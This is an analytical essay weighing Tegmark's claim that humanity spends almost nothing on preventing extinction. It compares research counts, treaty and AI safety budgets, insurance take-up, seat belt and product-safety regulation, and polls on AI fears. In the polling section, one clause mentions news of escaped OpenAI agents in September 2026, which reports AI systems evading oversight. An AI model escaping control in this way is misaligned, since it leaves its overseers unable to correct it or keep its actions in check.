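Tegmark's figure of 1% of GDP was a proposal, but his claim that humanity devotes a millionth of its resources to survival describes current spending, so it can be checked against budgets. Two comparisons have also helped spread the idea that this spending is tiny. One compares the amount of research on human extinction with the amount on dung beetles, and the other compares the budget of the treaty against biological weapons with that of a McDonald's restaurant. Both are accurate, but people tend to apply them far more broadly than the narrow facts they describe.

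### Papers on extinction and papers on dung beetles

The dung beetle comparison comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). In August 2012 Bostrom searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for four phrases and charted the number of papers on each. "Dung beetle" had the most and "human extinction" the fewest, with "Star Trek" and "zinc oxalate" (a chemical compound) in between.

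People who reproduce the chart rarely include Bostrom's caveat. In an endnote, he wrote that scholarly works on human extinction as such are rare, but that a great deal of academic literature bears on individual existential risks. Someone who studies missile early-warning systems or the spread of influenza has no need to write "human extinction", so the search would miss their paper.

The claim became broader as others repeated it. Muehlhauser, interviewing Tegmark for MIRI in 2014, cited Bostrom for the statement that humanity puts much more effort into dung beetles than into near-term existential risks. *The case for reducing existential risks*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, captions the chart with the claim that existential risk research receives less funding than dung beetle research. That may be true, but the chart counts papers and doesn't measure funding.

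*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019), a post on a forum about effective charity, repeats the exercise with Google Scholar. It found 1,830 results for dung beetles since the start of 2018 and 449 for human extinction. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the second figure to 940, and adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and dangerous gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Leaving out entries that Google Scholar lists only as citations then reduced the dung beetle results to 1,080, fewer than for the broadened extinction search. In a sample of the results, however, all the beetle papers were about beetles, while many of the risk papers had nothing to do with risks to humanity.

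Jehn, Engler and colleagues published a much more careful count in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025). They searched OpenAlex, an open catalog of academic work, for every document that mentions "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and found 3,437. They grouped these by shared references, removed groups on unrelated subjects (some medical papers use "existential risk" about a patient's illness), and kept 1,105 for their review. The number of documents per year rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. These figures still include some false positives, but a separate collection that researchers tagged by hand shows the same trend.

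The field has grown about fifteenfold since shortly before Bostrom drew his chart, or by roughly 23% a year, but it is still small and depends on a few people. Researchers in the United States and Britain produce around 60% of the work, and many of the most prolific belong to a handful of institutes. One of those, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, has since closed. The field probably still has fewer papers than dung beetle research, though Google Scholar and OpenAlex cover different material, so their totals aren't comparable.

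Like Bostrom, Jehn and colleagues warn that the literature relevant to these dangers is much larger than the literature that uses the two terms. Nuclear war, for example, doesn't form its own group in their results, although scientists have studied it for about as long as climate change. Presumably most people who work on nuclear war publish under other labels. *Mapping the Climate-Health Evidence Base (2007-2023)* (2026) covers 22,695 records on climate and health alone, more than six times as many as Jehn and colleagues' whole search returned. Few of those papers are likely to discuss the end of humanity, but many concern a danger that Tegmark put on his captain's list.

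### The treaty and the restaurant

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. In *The Precipice*, Ord observed that the convention's annual budget of $1.4 million was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. He based the comparison on the company's accounts, which implied that each restaurant McDonald's ran itself cost about $2.8 million a year to operate.

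Ord's comparison between the convention and a McDonald's restaurant still holds, though both have grown. The convention's support unit now has about $2.1 million a year and four staff, according to *The Next 50 Years* (2025), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. An average American McDonald's sells about $4 million of food a year, so almost half of that would have to be profit for the restaurant to cost as little to run as the convention.

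It compares the restaurant with a very small office, though. The convention has no international organization to carry it out, as a background paper by the convention's Implementation Support Unit (2025) explains. The unit has no inspectors. It organizes meetings, collects governments' reports on their laboratories, and encourages more countries to join. Member states created it in 2006 and agreed in 2022 to expand it from three people to four.

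Some of the treaty's work also gets money from outside the core budget. The European Union paid for a regional workshop in Qatar and a fellowship for young scientists. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC)* (2026) records a three-year grant of $4.5 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, for work in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Spread evenly, that grant equals about half the unit's whole budget each year. Governments also pay their own diplomats, and 119 delegations attended the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025.

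A fairer comparison is with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which does the equivalent job and has a budget of roughly $94 million, about 45 times the unit's. Its staff inspect factories and check that countries have destroyed their stocks. In December 2024 the United States proposed a biological counterpart at about half the cost, or around twenty times what the unit gets now, according to Richard Guthrie's report from the treaty meeting, *End of the first week* (CBW Events, 2024). At the same session, several delegations reminded other members to pay their contributions on time and in full.

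### AI safety and AI investment

80,000 Hours estimated around 2017 that the world spent $10 million a year on AI safety research and that only about 20 people worked on it full-time. Spending has grown a great deal since then, but nobody has a complete count.

The best-documented spending is philanthropic, because most large funders publish their grants. Tallies of those grants come to around $100 million for 2024, more than half of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Governments have also begun to fund prevention. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, has a budget of about £66 million a year.

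AI companies employ many of the researchers but don't publish what they spend on safety. That spending might be hard to separate out, because teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Counting staff avoids part of this problem. In 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated how many people worked on safety at each organization in the field, including companies, and his totals were about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other work. The estimates from 2017 imply a cost of about $500,000 per researcher. At that rate, 1,100 people would cost $550 million a year. The true figure could be much higher, since salaries at the leading companies have soared and experiments on large models use expensive computers.

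Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2025 put corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024, including mergers and acquisitions. That is about 2,500 times the philanthropic grants and about 460 times the rough total of $550 million. The second ratio is closer to what people usually want to know because it includes the companies' own safety staff. Both ratios could soon be out of date. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed a combined $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", without saying at the time how it would divide the money or how soon it would spend it.

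### Philanthropy for nuclear risk

Private funding for reducing nuclear risk, by contrast, has fallen. Estimates based on foundations' grant records put it at about $47 million a year before the largest donor, the MacArthur Foundation, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field, and a little over $30 million a year afterwards. It pays for much of the independent research on arms control, and for advocates, former officials and unofficial talks between rival countries.

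Governments spend far more. The American agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads also spends over $2 billion a year to keep nuclear material and know-how from spreading. Much of this work aims to stop terrorist groups or more countries from getting a bomb. A single bomb could kill hundreds of thousands of people without threatening the species, so whether the $2 billion counts as protection against extinction depends on how likely one thinks a small nuclear attack is to start a large war.

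The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. The campaign thinks this spending increases the nuclear danger. Supporters of deterrence think the weapons have prevented a world war since 1945, so they would count much of the $100 billion as spending on survival.

### Is it less than a millionth?

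The world economy produced about $77 trillion of goods and services in 2013, according to the World Bank. A millionth of that was $77 million, or roughly one cent for each person alive. The International Monetary Fund puts world output for 2025 at about $117 trillion, a millionth of which is $117 million.

80,000 Hours listed what the world spent on addressing several dangers around 2017. It calls the figures "highly approximate", and the wide range for nuclear security reflects this. A millionth of world output was then about $81 million.

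| Danger | Yearly spending around 2017 | Compared with a millionth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | over $300 billion | over 3,700 times |
| Nuclear security | $1 billion to $10 billion | 12 to 120 times |
| Extreme pandemics | $1 billion | 12 times |
| AI safety research | $10 million | one-eighth |

Climate spending alone refutes Tegmark's estimate if it counts as spending on preventing extinction. He can hardly exclude it, because his captain's list includes "overheating". The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group that adds up public and private investment in clean energy, efficiency and adaptation, put the total at $331 billion for 2013, the year of his essay, and $1.9 trillion for 2023, or about 1.8% of world output.

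Much of this money arguably isn't spent on survival, since a company that builds a wind farm wants to sell electricity and might have built it even if carbon dioxide were harmless. But the estimate for 2013 would be right only if that were true of all but about one climate dollar in 4,000. A better reason to leave out climate spending is that climate change probably won't kill everyone. 80,000 Hours thinks even 13 degrees of warming would be unlikely to cause human extinction directly, which is why it ranks nuclear war as the greater danger. That is a reasonable way to define the subject, but Tegmark defined it differently.

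He was right on a much narrower count. NASA's inspector general reported that the agency's budget for finding dangerous asteroids rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. Research on AI safety and on human extinction in general came to a few million dollars a year. Together these fall well short of $77 million, but the total stays that low only if it excludes both pandemics, which aren't on the captain's list, and nuclear security, which presumably is, under "on-board explosions".

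Even the narrow count has since passed a millionth of world output. NASA now spends more than $200 million a year on planetary defense, mostly to build a space telescope that will look for asteroids. Adding the $100 million in AI safety grants and the budget of Britain's institute gives about $400 million, or three to four millionths. That is about five cents a year per person, compared with the ten dollars that the parent in Tegmark's example pays for a safer stroller. Including companies' own safety research would raise the total somewhat, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the $40 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley's program would cost the United States alone.

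Tegmark's estimate was about resources, which could also mean people. A millionth of the world's more than 3.5 billion workers is about 3,600, and McAleese's 1,100 AI safety workers are less than a third of that. By this measure, the estimate may still be about right for extinction specialists, although nobody has counted those who work on the other dangers.

Spending on pandemics is the hardest to classify, because hospitals and disease laboratories help against ordinary outbreaks as well as the worst ones. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, a forum post about American biodefense, describes a presidential budget request that would halve the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a cut of about $5.4 billion. Congress need not approve the request, but if it did, the remaining half would still be about 46 millionths of world output. Most of the agency's work has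 little to do with extinction, though it is unclear how much of it would be needed against an engineered plague.

### Whether more money would help

Disagreement among its members holds back the Biological Weapons Convention more than lack of money does. In 2022 they set up a working group to find ways of strengthening the treaty, possibly including legally binding ones, and hoped it would finish before the end of 2025. The group's December session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that governments at the annual meeting that followed could not agree on a program of work or on rules of procedure. They adopted their report on the first of the three days they had set aside.

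Every decision under the Biological Weapons Convention needs consensus, so one government can block the rest. Doubling the budget of the treaty's support unit would not change that, but it would let staff help more countries write laws against biological weapons. *Reflections on the Biological Weapons Convention*, a visitor's account of the meetings, describes the treaty as dysfunctional, slow and not very useful against biological risks. On that view, it is good that the treaty costs only $2.1 million, and any extra money should go to vaccines or better masks.

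Estimates of the cost of saving a life by reducing extinction risk vary widely, even among people who favor spending more. 80,000 Hours finds it plausible that $100 billion would lower the risk of extinction this century by one percentage point, which works out at $1,000 per life saved among people alive today. It also cites a more detailed estimate by Greg Lewis of about $300,000 per life. Both figures are far below the official American value of a life, $14.2 million, but they differ by a factor of 300, and neither is based on a measured effect.

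Extra money could also go to the wrong risks. Bostrom feared that new research funds would go to fairly minor risks that established disciplines can study with familiar methods, rather than to larger, stranger ones. Current spending partly supports his concern. NASA's asteroid budget is about twice all philanthropic spending on AI safety, yet Ord thinks AI is 100,000 times more likely than an asteroid or comet to cause an existential catastrophe this century. However, the smaller asteroids NASA looks for could still destroy a city or region, and astronomers know how to find them. Researchers have no comparably reliable method for making a very capable AI system safe.

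### Treaties and rules that cost little

Some of the most important protections hardly appear in budgets. NTI credits the Biological Weapons Convention with dismantling more than 20 offensive weapons programs. Governments saved money by closing them, so anyone who measured effort by spending would count this success as a decline. Shulman and Thornley's proposal to take land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert would also cost very little, since it mainly requires a decision by the president.

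Cheap measures can also be worthless, and the Biological Weapons Convention provides an example. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, employing tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors who could have caught the violation. Still, CBW Events (2026) defends the treaty, which people often call weak, by pointing out that biological weapons have not become as widespread as many commentators feared. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the convention, because many generals also considered germs unreliable weapons, slow to act and liable to infect their own troops, and might have given them up without a treaty.

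## How carefully people handle dangers to themselves

Tegmark's stroller example supports his reproach only if people are careful about dangers to themselves and their families. What people buy and do is better evidence of this than what they tell interviewers, and American records are particularly good on insurance and seat belts. They show a lot of carelessness, and much of the care they show is required by law or by a lender.

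### Flood and earthquake insurance

Flooding is the most frequent and expensive natural hazard in the United States, yet only about 4% of homeowners have flood insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). Ordinary homeowners' policies exclude floods, so owners need a separate policy for them, usually from the federal program. Many homes stand on high ground and don't need one, so the 4% figure overstates the neglect. Neptune Flood's *Bridging the Flood Insurance Gap* (2025) estimates that 18% of properties at risk are insured against floods. Neptune sells flood insurance and benefits if the gap looks large, but its method probably understates the gap, because it counts every policy as covering a property at risk.

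Some places that later flooded had little flood insurance. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, 40% of residents in Orleans Parish (the city of New Orleans) had it, as did 7% of homeowners in nearby Tangipahoa Parish. After a flood in northern Vermont in 1998, the Federal Emergency Management Agency found that 84% of homeowners in the flood-prone areas were uninsured, although the rules required 45% of these uninsured owners to buy insurance. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) reports these figures and also how long people kept their policies. Of the 841,000 federal policies that began in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, about half after two years and 20% after eight. A policy ends when its owner moves, but the median American household stayed in one home for five or six years, so moving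 explains only part of the decline.

People bought many flood insurance policies after Hurricane Katrina, then dropped them at the usual rate. Nearly 1.3 million new policies began in 2006, and more than half had lapsed within three years. Owners in high-risk zones dropped theirs about as quickly as owners elsewhere.

Close to 30% of the single-family flood insurance policies in force in 2012 had lasted more than six years, according to Resources for the Future's *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance*. But a count taken at one moment catches the long-lasting policies and misses those that started and ended at other times. That figure and the earlier finding both fit a steady group of careful owners and a larger group who buy for a year or two. A recent storm doesn't reliably increase the number of policies. In roughly the year after August 2024, a period that includes Hurricane Helene, the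 number of federal policies fell in 37 states. Among the states that Helene damaged, only Florida and North Carolina gained policies, according to Insurify's *With National Flood Insurance Program Set to Expire, Fewer Are Buying Flood*.

Similarly, although insurers in California must offer earthquake cover to anyone who buys a homeowners' policy, only 15% of those policies had it in 2025, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Premium and Policy Count Data Call*.

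Some of these people may have been sensible to go without insurance. Earthquake cover costs a Californian homeowner $1,440 a year on average and usually comes with a large deductible. Owners may also expect the government to help them after a disaster. Congress provided $88.4 billion for relief and recovery after Katrina, though grants to individual households are usually small.

Price can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance* (2022), Collier, Huber and colleagues studied flood policyholders who lost part of a large subsidy. About a quarter cancelled, even though the new price was still below a fair rate. The cancellations closely followed periods of bad press about the reform, which suggests that people were reacting to the news as well as the price. But a family may be unable to afford even a policy priced below a fair rate, and research described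 in Bloomberg Government's *Poorer Americans Dropped Federal Flood Insurance When Rates Rose* (2025) found that a later price reform drove out poorer households in particular.

### Treating a small chance as no chance

Laboratory experiments remove the complications of tight budgets and government aid. In an experiment that Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey reported in 1993, people bid real money for insurance against a loss whose probability they knew. When the chance of losing was 1%, many people bid nothing, while others bid several times the expected loss. People seem either to dismiss a small chance or to worry about it a great deal, and few bid close to the expected loss.

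Many people don't ask how likely a danger is. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues cite a study of risky decisions in which only 22% of participants sought any information about probabilities. They suspect that a homeowner who hears of a 1% chance of flooding this year assumes it won't happen. At that yearly rate, the chance of at least one flood over a thirty-year mortgage is 26%.

Official maps encourage this all-or-nothing thinking. FEMA draws a line around areas with at least a 1% yearly chance of flooding. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Surface Tension* describes how people still think of themselves as either inside or outside that line, although many floods now happen outside it. The Society of Actuaries (2017) gives the example of an imaginary family in Baton Rouge who live just outside the line. They aren't required to buy flood insurance, and their agent never suggests it before the real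 storm of August 2016 puts two feet of water in their house.

In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther of the Wharton School trace such failures to six biases. Myopia leads people to give this year's premium more weight than a loss that may be decades away. Amnesia makes them forget the last disaster, and optimism makes them expect the next one to hit somebody else. Inertia keeps them doing what they did before, especially when they're unsure. Simplification leads them to consider only a few of the relevant facts, and herding leads them to copy neighbors who may know no more than they do.

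The flood records fit amnesia and simplification fairly well. The other biases are harder to detect in a count of insurance policies, and some combination of the six could explain almost any failure to prepare. The list is more useful for designing remedies. For example, Michel-Kerjan and colleagues propose flood insurance policies that last several years and stay with the house, so forgetful owners stay covered without having to renew each year.

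People also neglect preparations that cost much less than insurance. In FEMA's 2023 household survey, about half of American adults thought they were prepared for a disaster. Slightly more than half said they had taken at least three of a dozen recommended steps in the past year, such as storing supplies or making a plan. Because these figures are self-reported, they probably overstate how prepared people are.

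### Fire, life and children

Fire insurance is the best evidence that people take care. In 2024 the Consumer Federation of America estimated that about 7% of homeowners had no homeowners' insurance, which covers fire. Mortgage lenders require it, but roughly 40% of homeowners have no mortgage. Even if all the uninsured homeowners were in that 40%, about four in five homeowners without a mortgage would still be paying for insurance that no lender requires.

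The size of the risk alone doesn't explain these owners' choices. In a given year, about one insured home in 400 has a fire or lightning claim, while a house in an official flood zone has at least a one in 100 chance of flooding. But a homeowners' policy also covers theft, wind damage and lawsuits, and many people without a mortgage used to have one. They may have kept the policy their lender once required, in which case they benefit from inertia.

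About half of American adults have life insurance. No law requires it, though many get it automatically through their jobs. The money goes to the survivors, so a parent who buys it is preparing for a danger purely for the family's sake, much like the parent in Tegmark's example.

There is also some evidence that people are more careful about their children's safety than their own. A 2012 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development recommended that governments value a child's life at one and a half to two times an adult's, based largely on surveys of what parents would pay to make their children safer.

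Parents were less careful about their children's safety in cars until states passed laws on it. Tennessee passed the first state law on restraining children in cars in 1977, and every other state had followed by 1985. Over those eight years, the use of safety seats among young children rose from less than 15% to more than 50%, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*. Public Health Law Research's *Child Safety Seat Laws* summarizes a review of nine studies that found a median fall of 35% in fatal injuries to children after states passed such laws.

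Parents in 1977 presumably loved their children just as much, but they lacked the habit, the equipment and somebody to tell them what was necessary. Parents who want to be careful often rely on legislators to tell them how. In a survey by the motoring organization AAA, reported by Insurance Journal (2008), 54% of parents said they looked to state law for guidance on how to restrain a child.

### What the seat belt laws changed

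American adults were slow to wear seat belts, even though new cars had to have them from 1968 and using them cost nothing extra. A lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by about 45%. The counts below come from roadside observers, whose methods changed over the years, so small differences mean little.

| Year | Share wearing belts | Laws for adults |
|---|---|---|
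| 1979 | 11% | None |
| 1984 | 14% | First state law, in force from December |
| 1987 | 42% | More than 30 states |
| 2000 | 71% | Nearly all states, with tougher policing |
| 2025 | 91% | Every state except New Hampshire |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and others had tried persuasion first. In the late 1970s, a carmakers' group spent almost $1 million on advertising in southeast Michigan, and seat belt use rose by four or five percentage points. From 1981 to 1984, NHTSA enlisted doctors, schools, employers and civic groups across the country, and the national rate rose by about three points.

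Ignorance wasn't the main reason many Americans didn't wear seat belts in 1985. According to Marist Poll, a study for the carmakers that year found that 86% of Americans believed seat belts saved lives, but only 41% used them. The 41% is presumably self-reported, and CDC's *Occupant Restraint Usage in Fatal Crashes* gives the national rate at the end of that year as 23%.

New York's seat belt law was the first to cover adults. *Evaluation of New York State's Mandatory Occupant Restraint Law* (Rood, Kraichy and McCartt, 1987) reports that 16% of front-seat occupants observed were wearing belts in October 1984, before the law took effect. The figure rose to 57% the following April, then fell to 46% in September 1985, when fewer drivers expected strict enforcement. The paper estimates that the law saved 220 lives in its first year. The maximum fine was $50, and 90% of the fines were $25 or less,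 yet the risk of a fine persuaded many people to wear belts when the risk of death had not.

Before New York's seat belt law took effect, nearly two-thirds of the state's drivers told interviewers they favored it. Since only 16% of front-seat occupants were wearing belts at the time, many of these drivers must have wanted the state to make them do something they could already have done. But in a 1984 survey mentioned by ABC 17 News, 65% of Americans opposed mandatory belts. Drivers had also strongly resisted a requirement a decade earlier that kept some 1974 cars from starting until the driver buckled up. Belt use in some of those cars reached 60% or more, but Congress repealed the requirement the same year.

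Enforcement also increased seat belt use. Most early laws let police ticket an unbelted driver only if they had stopped the car for another reason. When police in Elmira, New York, ran a highly visible enforcement campaign, belt use rose from 49% to 77%.

The habit of wearing a seat belt now seems to sustain itself. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) reports belt use of 92% in states where police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt and 89% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. About 9% of front-seat occupants still ride unbelted, and they made up 40% of those who died in daytime crashes in 2024. Going without a belt would by itself raise their share of deaths to only about 15%, so they probably also drive faster or take other risks.

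### Who makes a stroller safe

It would be worth paying ten dollars more for a stroller that cut a child's chance of dying by one in 1.4 million, but no parent could detect that difference in a store, and most couldn't make sense of it if it were printed on the box. In 2001, Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether people understand such small risks by asking them to judge a chemical plant that might release a deadly gas. They told some that the yearly risk of death was one in 100,000, others one in a million, and others one in ten million. The groups judged the plant about equally dangerous. People could tell the risks apart only when they had a good deal of context, such as comparisons with more familiar dangers.

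Parents can get by without this skill because other people do the work for them. A 2008 federal law required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to write compulsory standards for baby products, and it published the one for strollers in March 2014, two months after Tegmark's essay. Before that, the standard was voluntary. Now an independent laboratory must test samples for hazards such as failing brakes, collapsing frames and gaps that could trap a child's head. The manufacturer must certify the result and enclose a registration card so that it can reach owners in a recall. In 2009 Maclaren recalled about a million strollers in the United States after their hinges cut off the fingertips of 12 children. Companies also know that injured families can sue.

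If both of Tegmark's strollers were on sale today, they would have to pass the same tests. The $49.99 model might well be safer, but its higher price might only reflect other features, such as nicer wheels. Parents who buy the cheaper one still get most of the protection without thinking about it.

### How regulators certify an airliner

Passengers know even less about the aircraft they board, and aviation regulators have gone furthest in replacing private judgment with numbers. The American and European rules for large airliners are nearly the same. The manufacturer lists everything the aircraft's systems do and works out what would happen if each function failed. It then sorts the failures by severity, and the rules limit how likely each class of failure may be.

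| Class of failure | Typical result | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators derived the last figure from the accident rate at the time. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft might have around a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each.

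Nobody can test a system for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. A computer that fails once in 100,000 hours is far too unreliable for a job whose failure would be catastrophic. If two such computers can each do the job alone, and nothing can disable both together, they would both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers must therefore also look for shared causes of failure, such as a fire or a common power supply. Whatever the calculation shows, the rules do not allow a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. Software has no meaningful failure rate, so the rules require stricter development and testing the more dangerous an error would be.

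The regulator reviews all this, along with the results of ground and flight tests, before it approves the design. After approval, manufacturers and airlines must report faults, and the regulator can order repairs to every aircraft of the type or ground them.

Aircraft safety regulation failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it, and the Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A numerical limit on risk is only as good as the assumptions behind the calculation, so somebody independent has to check them. Still, the United States grounded the aircraft for 20 months, so nobody had to persuade individual passengers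 to avoid it.

### Dangers with and without a regulator

People guard against some dangers to themselves and neglect others, so the evidence doesn't support a simple contrast between careful individuals and a careless species. The same person may fly in an aircraft built to a one-in-a-billion standard, wear a seat belt, insure the house against fire and ignore a flood risk of 1% a year. The difference is whether somebody else has examined the danger, set a standard and enforced it, not the person's character. The flood insurance evidence shows that enforcement matters, since many of the uninsured in Vermont were breaking a rule that nobody enforced.

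A sharper contrast would be between dangers that have a regulator and dangers that have none. Most threats that could end humanity belong at least partly in the second group, because no world authority can stop a dangerous project wherever it happens. Tegmark's later comparison between AI companies and a sandwich shop makes this point much better than the strollers do. The distinction also matters for his proposal for advocacy groups that would advertise and lobby. Advertising did little to increase seat belt use, while lobbying did a great deal. Carmakers paid for most of that lobbying, because the government had offered to drop a rule requiring airbags or other automatic restraints if enough states passed belt laws.

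Tegmark has a good reply, that people protect themselves through regulators. New York's drivers favored a seat belt law that most of them needed, and voters have put up with decades of rules about aircraft, baby products and restaurant kitchens. A society that does this much for individual safety and very little for its own survival has its priorities wrong, even if its members neglect to buy flood insurance. He could add that flood and earthquake policies protect money rather than lives, so turning one down is weak evidence of how much people value staying alive.

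The amounts spent also support him. Californians with homeowners' insurance spend an average of about $219 a year on earthquake cover, even counting the 85% who decline it. The world spends about five cents per person on preventing extinction, on a narrow count that leaves out climate, nuclear and pandemic spending. Californian homeowners are much richer than the average person, and a wider count would close much of the gap. But on the narrow count, even a group that mostly declines to insure against a personal danger spends thousands of times more per person on it than the world spends on preventing extinction. This reply supports Tegmark's complaint about society, but it undermines the example of the careful parent in the store, who was relying on the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

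## What surveys show about public concern and priorities

Most of what we know about how the public regards human extinction comes from opinion polls, which have asked whether people think it is likely, whether it worries them, and how it ranks against other political issues. Most Americans now say they worry about AI threatening human survival, but very few put AI near the top when they have to choose among political issues. Tegmark's complaint that "we're not worried" therefore describes the public's priorities better than its level of concern.

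### Whether and when people expect humanity to end

Public pessimism about human extinction is older than the current alarm about AI. In 2009 Bruce Tonn published a web survey of almost 600 people, 45% of whom believed that humans would become extinct. In 2015 Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley reported on a survey of about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. About a quarter of them put the chance of humans being wiped out within a hundred years at 50% or more, far above most experts' estimates. Some of them probably said 50% because they had no idea, as survey respondents often do.

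In September 2016 the polling company YouGov asked people in Britain what was most likely to cause human extinction. *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (Curtis, 2016) reports that 38% chose nuclear war, 31% climate change, 27% pandemics and 26% meteor strikes. Only 2% chose an alien invasion or a zombie outbreak.

The ranking of dangers can change when a pollster groups them differently. YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults whether a human extinction event was more likely to come from technology, such as AI or nuclear weapons, or from an environmental cause, such as climate change or an asteroid. 51% chose the environment and 27% chose technology, although nuclear war had led the list in 2016. Most respondents (79%) thought an extinction event unlikely, including 57% who thought it very unlikely.

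Americans gave gloomier answers in April 2023, when YouGov asked 1,000 of them how likely humanity was to end within various periods. About 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51% within a thousand. The ten-year figure was 30% among adults under 30 and 13% among those aged 65 and over.

### Concern about AI since 2023

Earlier that April, YouGov had asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". About 46% were concerned, 19% very and 27% somewhat. Critics pointed out that the question just before it quoted technology leaders on AI's "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people into saying they were worried.

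YouGov used the survey of 1,000 people to check, this time leaving the quotation until later and asking about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. People could also say that extinction by AI was impossible, and 10% did. The total was again 46%. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, and just ahead of an act of God. People who often used AI tools were more worried than people who never did (63% against 37%), so the concern didn't come mainly from unfamiliarity with the technology.

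In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity, at 42% and 45%. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, so the technology alone can't explain the rise among liberals.

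Party loyalty is the most likely reason for the difference. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a similar reversal in trust. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%. Between those dates, a Republican president who plays down the dangers of AI took office. The messenger may matter too. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found that warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

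### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters returned to the subject in September 2026, after news of the escaped OpenAI agents and calls from company leaders for slower development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure for concern. Of the 1,202 adults surveyed, 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). This wording is easy to agree with, because almost anything could potentially be a threat.

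A poll for Politico asked 2,064 adults how large the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, a total of 63%. Trump voters were less worried than Kamala Harris voters, but 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Harming people is much less severe than destroying humanity, so that result shouldn't count as another measurement of the same fear.

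People who worry about human survival may not be thinking of AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Someone who fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus is worried about a plausible existential risk, though not the one Tegmark writes about most.

Support for action on AI was even broader than concern about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Asked what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) found that 55% of 1,277 adults thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought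 it would be bad. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reported an October poll in which 64% thought AI was moving too fast.

Tegmark's claim that fewer than 5% of Americans want a race to superintelligence depends a good deal on the word "race". Polls that asked different questions found much larger minorities in favor of pressing ahead with AI. In the Politico poll, 31% wanted companies to keep building more advanced AI because of its benefits, while 48% said AI was already good enough and preferred a pause. In the Reuters poll, 23% thought it more important for the United States to stay ahead of other countries than to develop AI safely.

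### How AI ranks against other issues

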